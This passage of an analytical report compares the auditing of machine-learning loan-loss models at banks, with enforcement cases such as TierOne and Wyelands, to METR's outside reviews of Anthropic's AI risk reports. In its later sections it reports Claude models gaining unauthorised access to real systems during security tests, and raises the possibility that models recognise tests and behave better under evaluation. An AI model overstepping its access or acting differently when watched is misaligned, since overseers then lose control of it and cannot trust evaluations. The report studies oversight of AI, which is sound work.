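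A bank that already uses machine learning may therefore be receptive to an auditor's challenger model. But the executives in the experiment had no bonus or capital requirement that depended on the answer, and a bank's finance chief would consider both. Opinion outside the experiment is more divided. In a survey reported in Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026), half of finance leaders said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit.

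### When the model belongs to the bank

The study by Estep and her colleagues is the nearest to an experiment on a client's AI, but it tests how managers react to the auditor's estimate, not how auditors react to the client's. Existing findings suggest two opposite reactions from auditors facing a bank's boosted model. They would question the bank's figure more if they distrust algorithms in general, but less if they are impressed by uniform processes and large amounts of data.

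The second reaction seems more dangerous. A boosted model applies the same rules to every customer, much as Heartland applied its price indices. The choices that could bias the model are in the training data, where they are easy to miss. Joe, Vandervelde and Wu, whom the working paper on Heartland cites, found in 2017 that more quantified evidence could make auditors more comfortable with a subjective estimate even if the extra numbers added no new information. Validation files for boosted models contain many such numbers.

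The verification habit is probably the finding that applies best to expected credit loss models, because it comes from auditors' accounts of real work on many kinds of estimates. Findings about trust in a patent valuation apply less well to PDs. An auditor can check a PD model against a card lender's thousands of defaults instead of relying on the model's description, whereas a patent is a single asset with no past outcomes. Trust matters more for the stage 2 threshold, the recession scenarios and the overlays, because past outcomes are much less useful for checking them.

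The dollar amounts in these studies do not carry over to real audits. Participants worked alone and did not risk losing a client or being sued, two risks that push auditors' adjustments in opposite directions. Most were also too junior to decide an adjustment, although senior staff at one firm told the Heartland researchers that partners would probably consider a senior's recommendation.

Auditing standards also limit how directly a preference can affect the result. If the card lender had recorded £85m, £13m below the auditor's range, an auditor who distrusted the AI-based challenger could not simply propose an adjustment of half the difference. But the auditor might accept a more optimistic forecast from the lender and lower the bottom of the range to £92m, which would cut the misstatement to £7m. Reviewers should therefore look for this bias in the auditor's reasons for choosing the range.

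A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give two groups of auditors the same set of allowances and back-tests, telling one group that the probabilities of default came from a regression and the other that they came from boosted trees. In each group, some auditors should receive a sound allowance and others an understated one, because auditors who distrust every opaque model are no better at telling the two apart than auditors who trust them all.

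## Disputes and enforcement over loss estimates

Lawyers and enforcement officials can examine a disputed audit in more depth than a routine inspection allows, because they can question the auditors in person, search the bank's files and hear experts from both sides. Their cases therefore show what evidence counts against a loss estimate when someone seriously contests it.

### Old property valuations at TierOne

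TierOne, a Nebraska savings bank, expanded into construction and land loans in Nevada, Arizona and Florida before the property market collapsed. By the end of 2008 it had $186m of large impaired loans, which it probably would not recover in full, and an allowance of $16.4m against them. Under the incurred-loss rules then in force, the allowance depended mainly on what the mortgaged properties were worth on 31 December. TierOne calculated the shortfall on each loan with simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but many of the property values came from old appraisals.

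KPMG gave TierOne's accounts a clean opinion in March 2009. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of John J. Aesoph, CPA and Darren M. Bennett* (2016), the audit partner, Aesoph, and the senior manager, Bennett, had correctly identified the loss estimate as high risk. The bank's supervisor had raised its capital requirement, and TierOne exceeded one of the new minimums by only $12.4m. Further losses of about 7% on the impaired loans would have erased that margin, so managers had a reason to overvalue property.

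House prices in the counties where TierOne had lent fell so quickly that an appraisal could soon be out of date. The declines below are compounded from the quarterly figures that the SEC cited.

| County | Fall in median house price, 2008 | Fall from July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, Nevada (Las Vegas) | 34% | 22% |
| Maricopa, Arizona (Phoenix) | 36% | 24% |
| St. Lucie, Florida | 36% | 19% |

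TierOne used appraisals from 2007 or the first half of 2008, without any discount, for 34 loans in these three states totalling $54.2m. KPMG had set materiality at $1.9m, or 3.5% of that total. Some properties had been worth more than their loans, so a fall in price would not always have caused a loss, but the margin for error was small.

KPMG's audit team reviewed all 54 of TierOne's spreadsheets and objected to none of the values. It treated any appraisal less than a year old as current and recorded that market conditions had "not materially deteriorated". Bennett later testified that this conclusion did not make sense to him. The team also approved the bank's controls, although none of those it tested required anyone to check for outdated appraisals. In April 2009, the team learned of two appraisals that the bank had received before KPMG signed its opinion. These appraisals added $3.6m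 to the bank's losses in the first quarter of 2009, but the team did not investigate whether any of that amount belonged in the 2008 accounts.

As one of several defences, the auditors said the bank's controller had told them TierOne had recorded a 30% loss on its Nevada loans, close to the 33% fall in a local price index. But their working papers contained no record of the conversation, and the SEC found that much of the loss related to earlier years.

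The auditors had a better argument about the price indices, which included many foreclosures, whereas accounting rules define fair value as the price in an orderly sale. The SEC responded with figures from the auditors' own economist, which excluded distressed sales and still showed house prices falling by 18% in Las Vegas and 19% in Phoenix.

The auditors also argued that they had to judge only whether the total allowance was reasonable, not each property value. That would be a strong argument for a credit card portfolio, where errors on thousands of accounts can cancel out. At TierOne, a falling market had made many of the old appraisals too high, so the errors added up.

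Sidley Austin's *Brief of Respondent Darren M. Bennett* (2014) relied heavily on the argument that later events made reasonable judgements look careless. TierOne recorded large additional losses in 2009, its supervisor closed it in 2010, and its managers turned out to have deceived the auditors. Bennett's lawyers quoted the SEC's own explanation that its rule on auditors' conduct "does not permit judgment by hindsight". Three executives went to prison for hiding the bank's condition from KPMG and others, but the SEC replied that the fraud had not caused the gaps in the audit.

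In August 2016, the SEC barred Aesoph from practising before it for at least three years and Bennett for at least two. An appeals court vacated the decision in June 2018 because of a Supreme Court ruling on how the SEC appointed its in-house judges, a matter unrelated to the audit. Aesoph then settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of John J. Aesoph, CPA, and Darren M. Bennett* (2018) repeats the finding of improper professional conduct against him but imposes no sanction.

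That order also records that TierOne disclosed more than $130m of extra loss provisions in autumn 2009, after its supervisor required new appraisals. The gap between that figure and the allowance of $16.4m is limited evidence against the auditors, because prices had kept falling in the meantime and nobody has shown how much of the loss existed in December 2008. The better evidence was available to them at the time, in the price indices, the bank's own policy on old appraisals and the blank spaces in their working papers. An auditor who recoded a boosted LGD model perfectly could make the same mistake by accepting out-of-date property values as inputs.

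### A loan book the auditors did not understand

PwC's audit of Wyelands Bank for the year to April 2019 had more basic failings. Wyelands mainly lent to businesses against their unpaid invoices. Companies in the GFG Alliance, a group with the same ownership as the bank, had introduced an estimated 84% of its business. The FRC's *Sanctions against PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP and Jonathan Hinchliffe* (2025) lists six areas in which PwC and its partner admitted breaching audit requirements, including the provision for expected credit losses.

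The breaches happened mainly because the team did not properly understand the bank's lending or the risk from its links to the group. The PRA had already raised concerns about this with the bank, and the team did not examine them properly.

Such links can raise a loss estimate. Suppose a borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting because of its own problems. It would also default if a larger group it depends on collapsed, which has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the borrower's PD is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%. A model that used only the borrower's own accounts could estimate it at 2%. Neither recoding that model nor studying its SHAP values would reveal the missing risk, because the group is not among the inputs.

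PwC's fine fell from £4.5m to about £2.9m because it had cooperated, admitted the breaches and settled early. The partner paid £33,412, and both received a severe reprimand. The FRC did not allege that the audit had contributed to the bank's closure, and Wyelands repaid its depositors. The FRC penalised the auditors for how they had reached their opinion, so it did not need to show that the loss provision was wrong. This avoids much of the problem of hindsight but leaves open whether a better audit would have changed the figure.

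### Santander Consumer's two restatements

Santander Consumer USA, a Texas company that finances cars, mostly for buyers with poor credit, had to correct its accounts twice in 2016. About 40% of its loss allowance was for loans it had restructured to give struggling borrowers easier terms. US rules required it to assess these loans separately, by discounting the cash it still expected to receive. The SEC's *In the Matter of Santander Consumer USA Holdings Inc* (2018) states that the company was late in developing a model to identify these loans, so it assessed them together with its other loans. The company knew this approach was wrong but continued using it until the third quarter of 2015.

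The company also discounted the expected cash at the wrong rate, using the interest rate in the borrower's contract without the required adjustment for certain fees and costs. A small error in the rate can have a large effect on the allowance. For example, suppose a lender carries a loan at $7,500 and expects to collect $3,000 a year for three years. At 15%, those payments are worth about $6,850 today and the loss is $650. At 18%, they are worth about $6,523 and the loss is $977, which is 50% higher.

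American Banker's *Santander Consumer Restates Three Years of Results After SEC Inquiry* reports that Santander Consumer twice delayed its 2015 annual report while it answered the SEC's questions about how it set aside money for bad loans. According to Asset Finance Connect, the errors behind the second restatement, including one in the discount rate, emerged after the company replaced its auditor, Deloitte, with PwC. New auditors may notice problems their predecessors had grown used to, but by then the SEC's questions had also given everyone a reason to check the estimates more closely.

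In its first correction, Santander Consumer USA reported that its allowance at the end of 2013 had been $122m, or 6%, too high, and that the share of loans it wrote off had not changed. This favors the company, since it had not been hiding losses that year, but the SEC still considered the errors material. The company paid a $1.5m penalty in December 2018 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not bring this case against either auditor.

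An outsider could compare Santander Consumer's method with the accounting rule and see that it did not comply. Later defaults played little part in the dispute. Comparing the method with the rule also works for a boosted model, because an auditor can see that a bank has used the wrong discount rate without following 500 trees. However, an auditor who tested only Santander Consumer's existing models would have missed the main problem, which was that the company had not built one of the models it needed.

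The company also wrongly stated in its published notes that it assessed restructured loans by discounting expected cash flows, which was the required method. Disclosure was also at issue in Britain, in the FRC's *Disciplinary case relating to PwC's audits of Cattles plc* (2016). PwC accepted a £2.3m fine in a settlement that covered its work on the lender's loan loss provision and its failure to notice that the lender had not adequately disclosed its policy on impaired loans.

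### The shareholder suit against Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, lends to shoppers who want to pay later or in instalments. Its lending decisions are fully automated, and it developed its own scoring model. It sold shares to the public in September 2025 at $40 each. On 18 November it reported third-quarter provisions for loan losses of $235m, above the $215.8m analysts had expected. The shares had fallen to $31.31 by 22 December, when an investor, Dilip Nayak, sued Klarna and the banks that had sold the shares, as Bloomberg Government's *Klarna IPO Lowballed Burrito Loan Model's Risk, Suit Says* (2025) reports.

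Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violation of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025) alleges that Klarna's share-sale documents understated the risk that its loss reserves would rise materially within months. It claims the defendants knew or should have known of this risk because many of Klarna's borrowers were in financial difficulty or lacked financial knowledge, including people willing to borrow to pay for fast food. No court findings support these allegations, and the complaint does not name Klarna's auditor as a defendant.

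Klarna could defend itself by pointing to its prospectus, where it warned that it might have to increase its provisions, that its estimates could be wrong and that its longer loans led to higher provisions. The plaintiffs argue that a warning about what "may" happen is misleading if it is already happening.

In a year, Klarna's provisions rose from 0.44% to 0.72% of the value of purchases made through it. At the earlier rate, the quarter's provisions would have been about $144m, so the higher rate added roughly $91m. Expected-loss accounting requires provisions on new loans too, so the rate could have risen because Klarna was making more long loans, because its borrowers were becoming less likely to repay, or both. Internal forecasts and arrears figures from before September 2025 would help to separate these explanations and would be the best evidence of what Klarna knew.

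Investors had until 20 February 2026 to apply to lead the case against Klarna, according to DiCello Levitt's *Case Summary*. The complaint does not identify a fault in the scoring model, and the passages it quotes from the prospectus do not show that machine learning produces the allowance. The outcome of the case would not by itself show whether Klarna's model was sound.

### Why an absence of cases would prove little

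None of these cases depended on an auditor's failure to understand a machine learning model of expected credit losses. Even if no such case had ever become public, that would be weak evidence that auditors understand the models well.

One reason is that bad luck and a bad estimate can produce the same losses. Suppose the bank estimated that 3.0% of customers in the invented card portfolio would default, and 5% did. Under the one-factor model used earlier for back-testing, a year at least that bad has a 9% chance if the 3.0% estimate was right. If the true average was 4.0%, the chance is 24% and the allowance was £35m too low. An investor who initially thought that one lender in ten makes an error of that size should now put the chance that this bank made one at about 23%. A court would need much more evidence than one bad year, and many potential claimants would not find it worth suing.

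Investigators also tend to pursue what they can prove. An audit team that did not understand a boosted model would probably leave working papers with little detail. A regulator could prove this from the papers, without showing what a competent specialist would have concluded about the model. The published case would then be about missing documentation, even if the underlying problem was the model.

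Many disputes are also settled privately. The FCA (2024) notes that the administrators of London Capital & Finance, a failed British investment firm, reached confidential settlements to recover up to £25.5m from its former auditors, including PwC, with no admission of liability. That case did not involve a machine learning model, but a dispute over one could end the same way, and outsiders would not learn what had gone wrong.

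Cases that do become public can take years. The FRC announced its sanctions over Wyelands more than five years after PwC signed the audit opinion, and the SEC's last order against Aesoph came almost ten years after KPMG signed its opinion. At that pace, a flawed audit of a boosted model in 2025 might not become public until the 2030s.

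## Comparison with outside assessment of AI systems

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems also ask outsiders to check claims about models that nobody fully understands, though these claims concern safety rather than loan losses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes periodic reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its October 2026 review is similar enough to an audit to compare the two in detail.

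### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several kinds of danger, including misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is very unlikely. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page report, points out that the overall rating for this danger rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

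In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

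An auditor could take a similar view of a small loan book. Suppose a bank with a materiality threshold of £20m has £500m of card lending and an allowance of £10.5m against it. Even if the right allowance were twice as large, the £10.5m error would be below the threshold, so the auditor could accept the accounts without trusting the model. The auditor would have to reassess this if the bank's card lending grew tenfold. METR's agreement is also temporary, because it depends on a limit that Anthropic is working to remove.

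Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

Anthropic monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them. After reading examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report, METR judged this monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

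The public and private versions of the same report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In both examples the private version was less reassuring than the public one, though two examples do not establish a pattern.

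An auditor could not rely on a document the way METR relied on Anthropic's report in October. PCAOB staff criticised audit teams for doing little more than reading a bank's validation report, which plays much the same part in an audit as Anthropic's report did in METR's review. But METR stated its limits at the top of the review, whereas the audit teams had promised reasonable assurance in their signed opinions. METR could also say that it agreed with a conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, which an auditor cannot do in an opinion.

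In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and its wording, among other faults. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

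### Seven features compared

| Feature | Audit of expected credit losses | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to records | Auditor has a right to the bank's records and can refuse an opinion | Access depends on an agreement with the company |
| Claim to test | One amount at one date | Linked claims about the chance of a catastrophe |
| Error threshold | Materiality, set in money | Mostly verbal ratings, such as "low" |
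| Later outcomes | Defaults, often thousands a year | Lesser incidents |
| Independent benchmarks | Challenger models, other banks' allowances | METR's own tests, comparisons between developers |
| Personal liability | Regulators can fine or bar the partner | No comparable professional regime |
| Inspection of the assessor | PCAOB, FRC and others | No comparable inspector |

The second and third rows most affect what an assessor can conclude. An auditor can say that an allowance of £105m is £7m too low. Saying how far off a rating of "low" is would be harder, because readers may attach different numbers to the word. In a loss model, even a "significant" increase in credit risk has to be expressed as a number.

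The number of linked claims makes this worse. Suppose someone put figures on a simplified version of the argument: a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 20% chance that it could then do catastrophic harm, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. Their product is a 0.2% risk. If each figure should be twice as large, the risk is 1.6%, eight times as high. Errors in PD, LGD and EAD compound in the same way, but a bank can check each estimate against its records of defaults, recoveries and balances.

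Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in this field, because AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should behave more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses and looking for new evidence. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

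This is a strong objection to copying the audit. Accountants argued for years about when a lender should record a loss, and auditors could not test allowances against a common rule until standard setters wrote one. An assessor can still test the narrower claims in a risk report, such as whether a safeguard was running on a given date. Trying to test a vague claim also shows its author what is missing from it.

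Even with a numerical threshold, it can be hard to tell whether it has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody can measure the effect of AI on research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A bank that moves loans to stage 2 when their default risk doubles has the same difficulty, but misjudging a few of its thousands of loans hardly affects the total.

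METR is better placed on benchmarks than the table may suggest. It built MirrorCode with the research group Epoch AI. In this test, AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and METR (2026) reported that the agents could complete tasks that would take people weeks. METR has also compared developers with each other. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. But benchmarks such as MirrorCode mostly measure what a model can do. They reveal much less about what it would choose to do, just as a test of how well a PD model ranks borrowers reveals little about the level of losses.

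### How much access an assessor needs

Researchers had been arguing about access to AI systems for some time when METR began this work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguished several kinds of access.

- With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and study its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.
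- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train it further.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's code, training data, documents and internal test results.

Most outside audits of leading AI systems at the time used black-box access, which Casper and colleagues thought too weak for several reasons. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so rare failures are easy to miss. The auditor cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a safe answer may come from a filter. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

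More access allows stronger tests. An auditor who has the weights can search systematically for inputs that cause a failure, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally show. Access to the developer's documents and data lets the auditor trace a problem to its source and decide where to look next. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because a reader cannot interpret the result without that information.

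The main argument against wider access is the risk of a leak. The proposed safeguards are to let auditors run their tests through an interface that prevents copying of the weights, have them work in secure rooms, and bind them with legal duties like those auditors in other industries already have.

A reply later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), put more value on querying. It treats black-box access as the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. It also argues that black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat and carry less risk than deeper access. On this view, the open question is when an assessor needs more than black-box access.

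A bank's auditor uses white-box access to recode a boosted model and outside-the-box access to find accounts missing from its training data. But comparing predictions with later defaults gives the most direct evidence about the total loss estimate, and it requires neither kind of access. This suggests that deeper access matters most when there are no outcomes to compare with predictions, as when assessing the chance of an AI catastrophe.

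Black-box results may not match how current AI models behave in practice, although the reply also claims that they are sure to. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its own assessment, the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, the assessor gets a false result. A PD model cannot do this by itself, but its owner could build it to treat artificial customers differently from real ones.

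METR's October review is hard to place on this scale. It used outside-the-box information only as summarised by Anthropic, and involved no new queries to the models. Casper and colleagues would count access to such information as a different kind of access from querying rather than a higher level, because an assessor cannot test anything with documents alone.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026, calls for deep, secure and timely access, assessment of the whole organisation, and continuous auditing that responds to changes in risk. It also sets out several levels of assurance, which would help readers tell a light review from a thorough one. Financial auditing makes a similar distinction between a full audit and a limited review of interim accounts, which gives less assurance.

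Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's review, announced that a METR team would get "employee-like" access. Anthropic and several other companies had also pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the details of METR's access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

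An assessor can get a deeper look without the public getting more evidence. METR had already begun another assessment in August, on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment involved two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

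Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of a bank's accounts never see the auditor's working papers either, but they have more reasons than METR's readers to trust the assessor without seeing the evidence.

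### Outcomes too rare to count

Back-testing works for a card lender, which sees thousands of defaults a year, but not for catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor wanted to show from the record alone that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe was below 1%. If the chance were exactly 1%, the probability of a century without a catastrophe would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. That probability would fall to 5% only after about 300 years. The models also change every few months, so even a long record would describe systems no longer in use.

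Less serious incidents are more common, and could in principle help estimate the risk of a catastrophe as missed payments help a lender estimate defaults. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four occurred during security tests in which the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A bank can count how many customers with a missed payment go on to default, but nobody knows what share of incidents like these would lead to a catastrophe. Such incidents can therefore show that a safeguard failed, but counting them does not measure the size of the risk.

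Those four cases also show how hard it is to count incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found the fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

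### Tests of controls and a second pair of eyes

The missing transcripts are the same kind of fault as card accounts that never reach the loss model. An AI assessor can look for such gaps without understanding how the model works, by asking how the company knows it has collected every transcript.

Tests of controls should also carry over to AI systems. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the company then revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks to a more serious one, which resembles a restatement of accounts. Routine checks like those auditors make on a bank's controls could have found the gap much sooner.

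Separating the people who build a model from those who check it also seems to help. METR's staff found the miscounted survey answer, and Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. The reviews have also led to revisions. METR received one version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and expected the public version to follow the revision (METR, 2026). These examples do not show that METR would find a serious danger if there were one, but auditors rarely have the chance to show this about their own work either.

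Inspection of the auditors themselves is harder to copy. No body comparable to the PCAOB reads METR's unredacted evidence to check whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Cotra proposes that assessors publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can tell which assessors are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Publication is better than inspection where it is possible, because anyone can take part. But when the company has redacted the evidence, an inspector with access to the full file would be more useful.

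The PCAOB inspects audits against written standards, but an inspector of AI assessments would have no agreed standards to use. The inspector could begin with simpler matters, such as whether the assessors had recorded their evidence, tested whether it was complete and disclosed their conflicts of interest. Audit inspections suggest that this would be worthwhile, since many of the failings they find are of this kind.

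### Who pays the assessor

An old objection to financial auditing is that a company pays its own auditor and can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client. In listed American companies, the audit committee rather than management hires the auditor and sets the fee, and the company must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with it. An auditor who gives in to the client also risks a fine, a ban or a lawsuit. These measures give auditors reasons to resist pressure, but the company still pays them, and the committee that sets the fee is still part of the company.

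METR takes no money from Anthropic for its assessments, but it accepts free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR mostly used them for data analysis. Under Anthropic's own conditions, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces $10m of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic,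 but admits to having no proof that the money was meant for METR from the start.

The most serious of these points is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. An unpaid assessor who needs the company's permission to see its records may hesitate to upset it, for much the same reason as a paid one. Anthropic has since given up its veto over publication, which answers part of the complaint Gyges made in September. But the company can still withdraw access, whereas a bank that shut out its auditor would have no audit opinion to show investors.

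METR's published criticism is some evidence that it does not simply say what Anthropic wants. It has called one report far from adequate and another's evidence insufficient, and it told readers when redactions had removed the most useful material. A sceptic could reply that METR still agreed each time that the risk was low. Either an honest assessor or a slightly timid one could have produced this record, and later events are unlikely to show which METR is.

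*Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives. One alternative already exists in financial auditing, where the PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so no company can punish it by refusing to pay. AI developers could pay a similar levy to a body that chose the assessors. Whoever controlled that body's budget could then put pressure on it, as the SEC may be able to do with the PCAOB. The body would also have few independent assessors to choose from, because most people who understand these models well have worked for the companies that build them, or know someone who does.
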